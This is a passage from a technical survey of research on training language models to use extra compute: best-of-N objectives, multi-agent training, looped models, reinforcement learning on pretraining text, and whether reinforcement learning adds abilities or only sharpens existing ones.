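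In one protein design task, by contrast, training for the best of eight samples produced an average single-sample score of 9.8, compared with 3.2 for standard reinforcement learning. Standard training settled on a safe type of protein with a mediocre score, while training for the best of eight found a better type. As with the models that learned to copy their input program, rewarding rare successes helped the model escape a local optimum. In a second protein task without such a local optimum, training for the best of eight lowered the single-sample score from 7.3 to 5.7 but raised the best-of-32 score from 8.9 to 9.9.

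These weights add almost no computation to training because they only rescale gradients that training already computes, but they make those gradients noisier. When N is large, most of the update comes from a few rare successes, and Ousherovitch and Tewari report that the extra noise can harm performance.

The gain also depends on how well the system selects among the attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-priced models 100 programming problems each. With one attempt per problem, the models got 419 of the 500 right. When each model wrote three programs and then judged which was best, the total fell to 376, partly because the judging step sometimes returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing among the same programs by running the example tests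 in the problem statement gave 453 and was also cheaper.

In their cost comparison, one attempt by a strong model solved more problems for less money than three attempts by a weaker one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77 per cent of 60 mathematics problems at 5 cents per problem, and 87 per cent at 18 cents with three attempts and a judging step. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95 per cent with one attempt at 10 cents. None of the cheap models had been trained for this procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how much such training could help.

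### Estimating the best of many from a few

Best-of-N training has a practical difficulty. A user may sample 500 answers to one important question, but a trainer with thousands of prompts can afford only a few dozen rollouts on each. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, published in May, estimate the larger number from the smaller by assuming that the highest rewards follow the upper tail of a normal distribution. Their method, called Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), works as follows:

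1. The model writes m rollouts for a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The trainer takes the top quarter of the scores and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. It estimates the expected best score among N rollouts as μ + c · σ, where c depends only on N and on the fraction kept.
4. It gives the rollouts in the top quarter credit according to how much they raise this estimate.

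For N = 128, c is about 2.7, and for N = 512 it is about 3.6. If the top quarter has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 128 should score about 7.7 and the best of 512 about 8.6. A rollout that scores far above the others gets extra credit because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, with 64 rollouts per prompt, and tested it on 250 new prompts. The scores come from the same reward model that guided the training:

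| Method | One attempt | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | −1.13 | 12.15 |
| GRPO with the division | 0.45 | 13.12 |
| Compute Aligned Training's best-of-N weights | −0.80 | 12.48 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 13.72 |

TEA did best in both columns. With only 16 rollouts per prompt, its best of 512 was still higher, at 15.2 compared with 14.3 for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. But GRPO normally includes that division, which alone produced about 60 per cent of TEA's gain at 128 attempts. A separate language model judged TEA's answers better than those of GRPO with the division on 136 of the 250 prompts, which is too close to half to show a clear difference in quality.

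Li and colleagues found that setting N to 512 in the formula gave worse results than setting it to 128, even when they measured the best of 512 samples. They therefore treat N as a setting for how strongly to emphasise the top scores, rather than as the literal number of samples. The assumption about the tail also requires graded rewards, because scores of 0 and 1 have no tail to extrapolate.

### Training a team of agents

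A developer may also know that the model will work with other agents. According to Raschka, the "Ultra" setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as "Max" but speeds up the work with four sub-agents. Training for this kind of teamwork has to reward using other agents' results, a skill that training a model to solve problems alone never exercises.

*TMAS* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves a problem in up to 20 rounds, with one language model playing five roles. In each round, solution agents write eight solutions in parallel, and verification agents check each solution eight times. A summary agent condenses the checks into a short note on each solution. An experience agent stores reliable intermediate results and known mistakes, and a guideline agent records which strategies the system has tried. In the next round, each new solution has an 80 per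 cent chance of building on the earlier solutions and the stored experience. Otherwise, the solution agent gets only the problem and the list of strategies, and looks for a different approach.

Wu and colleagues train the model with GRPO on three kinds of task. The first is to solve a problem without help, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the second, all rollouts get the earlier solutions, but only half also get the stored experience. A correct rollout in that half earns a bonus of β · (1 − p_base), where p_base is the success rate of the other half and β is the largest possible bonus. The bonus is therefore large only when the problem is hard to solve without the experience. In the third task, the model gets a list of strategies and is rewarded for correct solutions that use a new one:

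| | New strategy | Strategy already on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1.0 |

All three rewards are for writing solutions. Checking, summarising and storing results have no reward of their own, so the model mainly learns to use the team's notes better.

The tests used 50 hard olympiad problems and 100 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. These are the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in percentages, with rounds numbered from 0:

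| | Olympiad, round 1 | Olympiad, round 19 | Expert questions, round 1 | Expert questions, round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 6.6 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| With it | 15.4 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 28.2 |

More than half of the final advantage was already present in round 1, so a good part of what the model learned was probably how to solve problems better in general. The model also improved more between the first and last columns for each test, by 15.5 points instead of 10.4 on the olympiad problems and by 4.0 instead of 1.6 on the expert questions. Wu and colleagues also trained a version with the correctness reward alone, which reached a lower peak and got worse in later rounds. This suggests that the rewards for using experience and finding new strategies did help the model use a long budget.

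On a full set of 400 olympiad-level problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 per cent by itself and 73.5 per cent with both the team and the training. A 30-billion-parameter model rose from 64.9 to 77.2 per cent with the team alone.

These gains take a lot of compute. One round takes 8 solutions, 64 checks, 8 summaries and 2 updates of the stored notes, so 20 rounds take 1,640 calls to the model, each with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The training ran on 256 processors and also needed a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to produce the example histories. Adding agents didn't always help. Sixteen checks per solution gave worse results than eight, and going from 8 to 12 parallel solutions brought little or no reliable gain.

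## Learning to use extra compute without a separate reward stage

The methods described so far come after pretraining and need either a reward or chains of thought to copy. Researchers have also tried to teach models to use extra compute with only existing text. In one approach, the extra steps take place inside the network and the model samples no tokens between them, so gradients can pass through the steps and the next-token loss can train them directly. In another, the model still writes out its thoughts, but the reward depends on how much they help it predict the next word of a text.

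### One pass through a looped model

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each token through some of its layers several times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. It predicts a token as follows:

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers, e.
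2. The software fills another set of lists, the state s₀, with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers, R, combines e with the current state to produce a new state. It runs r times: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token.

With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, Geiping and colleagues chose the number of loops, r, at random for each small batch of text, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. The loss was the usual next-token loss on the final probabilities.

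That loss reaches every loop through the chain rule of calculus. Each loop uses the same weights, so the gradient is a sum:

gradient = Σ (effect of state sᵢ on the loss) × (direct effect of the weights on sᵢ), summed over loops i

Suppose the state is a single number and the block is R(e, s) = w·s + e, with w = 0.5, e = 1 and s₀ = 1. Three loops give states of 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Per unit of change in w, the final state changes by 1.75 through the third loop, 0.75 through the second and 0.25 through the first. Training adds these three effects to update w, which adjusts all three loops without a target for the states in between.

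To save memory, Geiping and colleagues passed gradients through only the last eight loops. If the toy model passed gradients through only its last loop, it would keep 1.75 of the total gradient of 2.75.

The loss doesn't guarantee that a model will use its loops. In Huginn's first large run, the states for different tokens became almost identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run worked, with a lower learning rate and changes to how the layers rescale their numbers.

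The Ouro models, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, repeat their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times. They make a prediction after every loop, and a small extra component, the exit gate, gives a probability pₜ of stopping after loop t. Training minimises

Σ pₜ · (next-token loss after loop t) − β · H(p), summed over loops t

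where H(p) is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is high when they are spread out. Suppose the losses after the four loops are 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.15, and the exit probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first term is then 1.30. With that term alone, the gate would favour the last loop because its loss is lowest. The last loop would then get more training and improve further, until the model always used all four. The entropy term prevents this.

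In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue when another loop would lower the loss by more than about 0.005. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scored about 66 per cent with an average of 2.5 loops and 67 per cent with all four.

### Where the gains stop

Huginn scored 57.2 per cent on easy school science questions with 4 loops, 66.1 with 8, 68.4 with 16 and 69.9 with 32. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it solved almost none with one loop and 35 to 42 per cent with 32, depending on how strict the grading was. On harder science questions, extra loops helped for longer when the prompt contained more worked examples. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 loops with one example, and 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

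Zhu and colleagues tested the larger Ouro model, which has 2.6 billion parameters, with up to eight loops. The MMLU scores are for the base model, and the mathematics scores are for a version fine-tuned on written reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
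| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

The second loop brings most of Ouro's gain, and performance peaks at three or four loops. With eight loops, the score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, is about half its peak. Ouro therefore shows none of what Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The score drops even though the model used eight loops for its first 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Zhu and colleagues switched to four after the loss became unstable.

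*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on artificial tasks, where a model trained with eight loops on problems of up to 12 reasoning steps could solve some longer problems when it ran for more loops. Huginn's results don't establish whether running more loops than were used in training helps, because its training often used 32 loops or more.

### What a loop is worth

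Running a block again takes as much arithmetic as running a new block of the same size, but adds no parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much is lost by reusing the old one. They trained 116 small models, all of which sent each token through 20 layers in total, and fitted a scaling law in which the number of parameters is replaced by

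effective parameters = N_once + r^φ · N_loop

Here N_once is the number of parameters that run once, and N_loop is the number that run r times. φ would be 1 if repeating a block helped as much as adding new ones, and 0 if repeating it didn't help. The estimate was 0.46, so running a block four times is worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks. A four-loop model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

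Passing gradients through only the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did, reduced φ to 0.38. It also lowered the loss for a given training budget, because the saved compute could be used for more training. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies this trade-off by varying the number of loops that gradients pass through independently of the number the model runs. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) extends the scaling laws to models with many specialised subnetworks, and treats the gain from looping as bounded.

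Looped models seem to compare better with ordinary ones on reasoning than on next-token loss. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared a 12-layer block run twice with a model of 24 separate layers, after 250 billion tokens of training each. According to Le and colleagues, the looped model averaged 34.3 per cent on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 per cent for the 24-layer model, but was worse at predicting text. The advantage did not extend to a four-layer block run six times, which scored 4.5 points below the 24-layer model.

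Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that looping seems to help a model combine what it knows, but not store more. In their tests on invented biographies, models stored about two bits of factual information per parameter with or without looping. But on nested arithmetic problems that the model had to answer immediately, three layers run four times reached 92.2 per cent accuracy, while twelve separate layers reached 34.8 per cent.

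Ouro's two models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, reportedly match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Not all of this performance is due to looping, since the last stage of Ouro's pretraining included 90 billion tokens of questions with answers or full chains of thought.

Loops also slow a model down. Le and colleagues cite a test in which Huginn generated 726 tokens per second with 8 loops and 201 with 32. Each loop normally keeps its own record of earlier tokens in memory, so memory use grows with the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. Ouro can keep only the last loop's record while writing an answer, which cuts this memory use to a quarter and barely changes its GSM8K score. Its exit gate saves less compute than it could, because the released software runs all four loops even when the gate selects an earlier prediction.

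### Thoughts without words

Coconut, from December 2024, was an earlier attempt to let a model think without words. It feeds the network's last internal state back in as the next input, where a written chain of thought would have a token. Gradients can pass through this state, as they do through a loop. But each "continuous thought" takes up a position in the text, so the text grows with the amount of thinking. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives this as a difference from looping, which doesn't lengthen the text.

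Developers can't read the intermediate steps in either design. Ouro offers a partial substitute because it makes a prediction after every loop. Zhu and colleagues report that these predictions agree with the model's final output more closely than written chains of thought do. But they show only what the model would have answered after each loop, not why.

Looping has not replaced written reasoning. The Ouro models that achieved the mathematics scores above had learned to write chains of thought from 8.3 million examples of mathematics, code, science and conversation. They looped four times for every token in the chains they wrote.

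Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, without success. The fast software for generating rollouts requires every token to take the same path through the network, which conflicts with early exits. When they fixed the number of loops at four, training ran normally but the model didn't improve. They suspect that such small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

A 2026 method called RLTT got better results by applying the reward to the predictions after every loop instead of only the last. Le and colleagues report that it raised the larger Ouro model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, to 86.0 per cent, compared with 71.6 for ordinary GRPO. A model that learns to use its loops without a reward can therefore still benefit from one. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so part of the gain may come from the model finishing its answers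 sooner.

### Rewards from ordinary text

In March 2024, Eric Zelikman and colleagues, who had developed STaR, introduced Quiet-STaR. It trains a model to write short thoughts while reading ordinary text, and rewards the thoughts that help it predict what comes next. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, object that a model can exploit this reward by repeating the target token in its thought. Their own method, RPT, requires an explicit guess:

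1. The trainer cuts off a text at some token.
2. The model writes eight chains of thought of up to about 8,000 tokens, each ending in a guess at what comes next.
3. A guess earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model.

Most tokens are easy to predict without thinking, so a small model first selects the positions where its own predictions are uncertain. The main run used solutions to 4,428 competition problems and lasted 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step. It generated about 2 million chains of thought to predict 256,000 tokens. Beam's pretraining processed that many tokens about every 0.02 seconds.

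Dong and colleagues started from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. At the hardest positions in held-out mathematics text, that model predicted 20.4 per cent of tokens correctly without thinking and 1.4 per cent when it thought first. RPT raised its accuracy with thinking to 23.8 per cent. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9 to 71.1. These gains are modest for the compute, and they came from applying RPT to a model that could already reason, with mathematics as the training text.

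Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward a thought for any improvement in the prediction. For context x, true next token y and thought z, the reward is

log π(y | x, z) − log π_avg(y | x)

where π_avg is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts y without a thought. If π_avg gives the true token a probability of 0.2, a thought that raises it to 0.5 earns 0.92, and one that lowers it to 0.1 earns −0.69. Unlike RPT's reward, this one distinguishes between thoughts even if none leads to the right guess. The model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for one randomly chosen position in each document.

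Training with RLP on 170 million tokens took as much compute as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. Qwen3-1.7B-Base initially averaged 34.2 per cent on a set of mathematics and science tests. Its average rose to 38.0 per cent after the ordinary pretraining and to 43.4 per cent after RLP. Training with RLP on web pages raised the average to 42.1 per cent. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT at equal compute, and RLP averaged 42.9 per cent to RPT's 35.7.

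RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.8 to 61.3. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model scored 65.3 without RLP and 68.1 with it, so the advantage shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Apparently, this model would have learned most of what it gained from RLP in later training anyway. On one of the three measures in the average, science questions with sampled answers, the RLP version ended up two points behind.

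Both methods have a reinforcement learning objective, because they use a policy gradient to make the better thoughts more likely. They don't need a separate collection of problems with checkable answers, because any text already contains the next token to check against. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the same idea to longer stretches of text, using the next segment as the reference.

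RLP is also close to maximum likelihood. Its reward is the log-probability of a reference answer minus a baseline, so on average it optimizes the same lower bound on the likelihood as the methods for unverifiable answers described earlier, but it omits their supervised term and trains only on the tokens of the thought.

### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

RPT and RLP both start from models that have finished or nearly finished pretraining. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, by Rachit Bansal, Clara Mohri and colleagues at Harvard, tests how much pretraining a model needs before rewards become useful. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained copies of each checkpoint in several ways:

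- reinforcement learning on final answers, using GRPO;
- supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem;
- supervised fine-tuning on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem;
- supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which is the usual order.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it matched the usual training order and beat fine-tuning on one solution per problem, although the model never saw a worked solution outside pretraining. When fine-tuning used all 23 solutions per problem, it gave the best pass@8 and pass@32 without reinforcement learning.

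Results from checkpoints before 10 billion tokens were unreliable. Some runs improved and others did not, even when only the random seed differed. Training rewards looked nearly identical in good and bad runs, and the difference showed up only on held-out problems. The published scores for these checkpoints come from the successful runs, so a developer could reach them that early but should not expect to.

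On the harder problems of MATH, reinforcement learning helped but still did worse than the usual order of training. A 4-billion-parameter model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially and brought reinforcement learning level with supervised fine-tuning.

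Early checkpoints rarely succeed, which could make many rollouts per problem necessary. To test this, the team trained the model with either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem on two sets of problems, one that the model often solved and one that it solved at most 8 times in 64. Final accuracy was similar with either number. The model learned more from each problem with 64 rollouts, but it needed much less compute to reach comparable accuracy with 5, especially on the hard set.

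Reinforcement learning also barely changed the model's scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. This agrees with the earlier evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

Finally, the team combined the two objectives. At each step they calculated one update from a batch of rollouts and another from a batch of worked solutions, each with its own optimiser, and applied the average. At every checkpoint, this gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, and it preserved the model's other abilities. Single-attempt accuracy was lower than with either objective alone, so the combination suits a developer who can make many attempts and check them, but not one who needs a single answer. The paper's abstract says the combination is better on all metrics, but the paper's own results contradict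 this.

### Readability and scale

| Approach | Form of the extra steps | Largest reported test |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Internal states | 3.5 billion parameters, 800 billion tokens |
| Ouro | Internal states, plus written reasoning after fine-tuning | 2.6 billion parameters, 7.7 trillion tokens |
| RPT | Written thoughts | 14 billion parameters, about 256,000 positions in text |
| RLP | Written thoughts | 14 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens with one position per document |
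| Early reinforcement learning | Written solutions | 4 billion parameters, after up to 50 billion tokens of pretraining |

Only looping has been used in pretraining on trillions of tokens, but its extra steps are hidden. Even Ouro is small next to Beam, which has nine times as many active parameters and trained on three times as much text. RPT and RLP keep the thoughts readable, but they have to generate thousands of tokens to learn from a single token of text. That much generation makes them more plausible as a late addition to pretraining than as a replacement for it.

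## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about what such a rise means. Some think the base model could already find most of these solutions and training only made it find them more often, which is usually called sharpening. Others think training produces solutions that the base model would almost never have written, which is called discovery. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, pretraining sets the limit on what a model can do, and a user with a perfect checker could get much the same results by sampling the base model many times.

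### What pass@k measures

The usual test compares pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. With one attempt per problem, the trained model nearly always scores higher. As k grows, the base model's rare successes raise its score. If the base model catches up at k = 256, it could already solve the problems that the trained model solves. If the trained model stays ahead, it has presumably learned something new.

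Lucky guesses make pass@k harder to interpret on AIME. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. Its pass@1024 would be 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64 per cent, without doing any mathematics. Language models don't guess evenly, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. Luck matters much less on programming problems, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

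The choice of k is also arbitrary. A base model gives every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. Suppose a solution requires the model to check and revise its work six times in a row, and the base model does so with probability 0.1 each time. It then writes the full chain once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the full chain appears in 53 per cent of attempts. Training has only made an existing behaviour more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in a thousand attempts before.

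Setlur and Kumar argue that discovery works by chaining skills the base model already has. They expect discovery when a model is better at checking solutions than at writing them, because another round of checking then makes success more likely and training reinforces the longer chain. They expect mostly sharpening when rollouts have fewer than about 8,000 tokens, the problems are narrow, and the reward is 0 or 1.

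### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) to versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given more attempts, typically tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

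To check for lucky guesses, they read the chains of thought for GSM8K questions that a model solved, but in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result on GSM8K. The same check on AIME covered only a handful of problems.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems, which raised single-attempt accuracy on those problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered pass@256. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of six methods, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy on new problems of the same kind stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling from the trained model more randomly, so that its output was as varied as the base model's,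 recovered only part of the lost coverage. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, because it was trained on R1's solutions rather than its own.

These models were small by today's standards, and the team limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens in its own runs. Setlur and Kumar expect sharpening under similar conditions. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with much longer training.

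### What gets amplified

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text the Qwen models learned from, so it is hard to tell what reinforcement learning added. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The pretraining text included three sets of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in words.

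After pretraining, the models used a mixture of formats, but reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions quickly removed the variety. The smaller model was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs before it had finished its first pass through the questions, and most of its gain in accuracy came during that switch. By the end of training, a majority vote among 64 attempts was about 5 points more accurate than at the start, while pass@64 had fallen slightly.

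During training, models usually settled on the format that was most accurate at the start, but not always. One model began with 62 per cent of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 per cent in TinyGSM's, then moved to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the model moved to OpenMathInstruct1's format and its accuracy dropped. The 1-billion-parameter model settled on explanations in words, even though it had used them least at the start, when TinyGSM's format was more accurate.

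The training also helped on problems it hadn't covered. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, the larger model's score on MATH-500 rose from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent. The model's pretraining had included similar problems, so some of this gain may again come from choosing the best format. On recent AIME problems, single-attempt accuracy barely changed but pass@64 improved, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

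A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats and prevented the fall in pass@64, with almost no loss in single-attempt accuracy. But this doesn't always work. When Yue and colleagues added such a penalty, pass@128 got much worse.

### The whole pipeline in chess

By 2026 researchers could study how the result depends on the amount of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where software can check every move and even tiny models play reasonably well. They trained models in three stages:

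1. Pretraining on up to 52 billion tokens of human games, with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought made of chess moves. A pretrained model samples several ways the game might continue, and software merges them into a tree and writes out its branches, followed by the correct line.
3. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move is correct and 0 otherwise.

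From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted a joint scaling law for single-attempt success:

success rate = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here L is the next-token loss on games held back from pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the reinforcement learning compute in arithmetic operations. So f(L) is the success rate after 10²⁰ operations, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase. Their fitted curves for puzzles of medium difficulty give these values:

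| Pretraining loss | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

Lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.45 adds 11 points before reinforcement learning and 29 points after it, so better pretraining helps more when reinforcement learning follows. The gain g from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute depends mostly on how much text the model was pretrained on. It rises by about 1.7 points with ten times as many pretraining tokens, and by roughly one point with ten times as many parameters.

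When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, the law predicted that run's success rates with a typical error of 2 points. The error was nearly 5 points when they left out every run of the largest size, 680 million parameters, so predictions for larger models are less reliable.

The law also suggests how to divide a fixed compute budget, measured in arithmetic operations rather than processor-hours, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model learns little from rewards. As the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises, from about 20 per cent where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28 per cent where a 680-million-parameter model is. Nearby splits do almost as well. By the rough estimate given earlier, between a third and two fifths of the arithmetic used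 to train Beam went to reinforcement learning. That continues the trend, but Beam's budget was thousands of times larger than any in the chess study, so the law can't establish whether the split was good.

This advice applies when the model gets one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

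### What changed in the chess policy

Shen and colleagues also looked at how one 50-million-parameter model's choice of moves changed. They calculated the probability of every legal move, averaged over 128 sampled chains of thought, before and after reinforcement learning. Under uniform sharpening, the new probabilities would be proportional to a fixed power of the old ones:

π_after(move) ∝ π_before(move)^α, with α greater than 1

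With α = 2, for example, moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Training had affected different positions in different ways, and the best single value of α, 1.35, accounted for only 17 per cent of the change.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent into the top three, which the paper calls tail discovery, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 changed so little.

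"Discovery" overstates what happened in some of these cases, because the model could already find the move by the pass@k test. A move with a probability of 4 per cent has a 48 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, and a 93 per cent chance in 64. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about 16,000 attempts on average, if the moves are independent. Small increases in the probabilities of single moves can therefore bring whole solutions within reach.

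After training, the models' chains of thought included more and better moves but didn't extend further ahead, and the models still struggled with solutions more than five moves deep.

To see whether the scaling pattern extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens predicted faster improvement. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach chess to existing language models, and all of them stopped improving far below expert level. The paper's further experiments suggest that pretraining hadn't given the models a good enough understanding of chess.

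### A trillion parameters

Larger models gain more from the same training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the improvement in efficiency tended to level off as the models grew. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for each token. Like DeepSeek with R1-Zero, they started reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Their model scored 89.1 per cent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model trained in the same way reached 71.7 per cent after 5,200 steps.

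Tang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning discovers new ways of reasoning by tracking coverage early in training. They measured it as pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Coverage rose at first and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers new ways of reasoning and then sharpens them. In the smaller models of 2025, by contrast, coverage shrank during training.

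The early rise doesn't prove that training added abilities. At k = 1,024, a single lucky guess counts as a solution, and a base model may fail only because it doesn't finish its answer in the required format. Tang and colleagues also raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during this stage, which may have made room for some solutions that were previously too long. The levelling-off is ambiguous too, because pass@1024 can't rise much further once the model solves nearly every problem in a benchmark.

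They still argue that pretraining sets a firm upper limit, and that reinforcement learning can't invent a proof technique that was absent from the pretraining text. Their experiments don't test that claim directly, but do show that the limit depends heavily on model size. The smaller model needed a specially designed reward before it would structure and check its work, while the larger one began to do both without it. The smaller model also learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own attempts, scoring 78.0 per cent on AIME 2026 after distillation and 65.3 per cent after reinforcement learning.

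### How much comes from longer answers

A trained model may do better because it reasons better or because it reasons for longer. Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the starting point for the newer model. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate that model's score at the older model's answer length. He credited any advantage at equal length to better reasoning and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

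| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier attributed about half of the gain to longer answers. They had measured the newer model with its reasoning switched off, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's.

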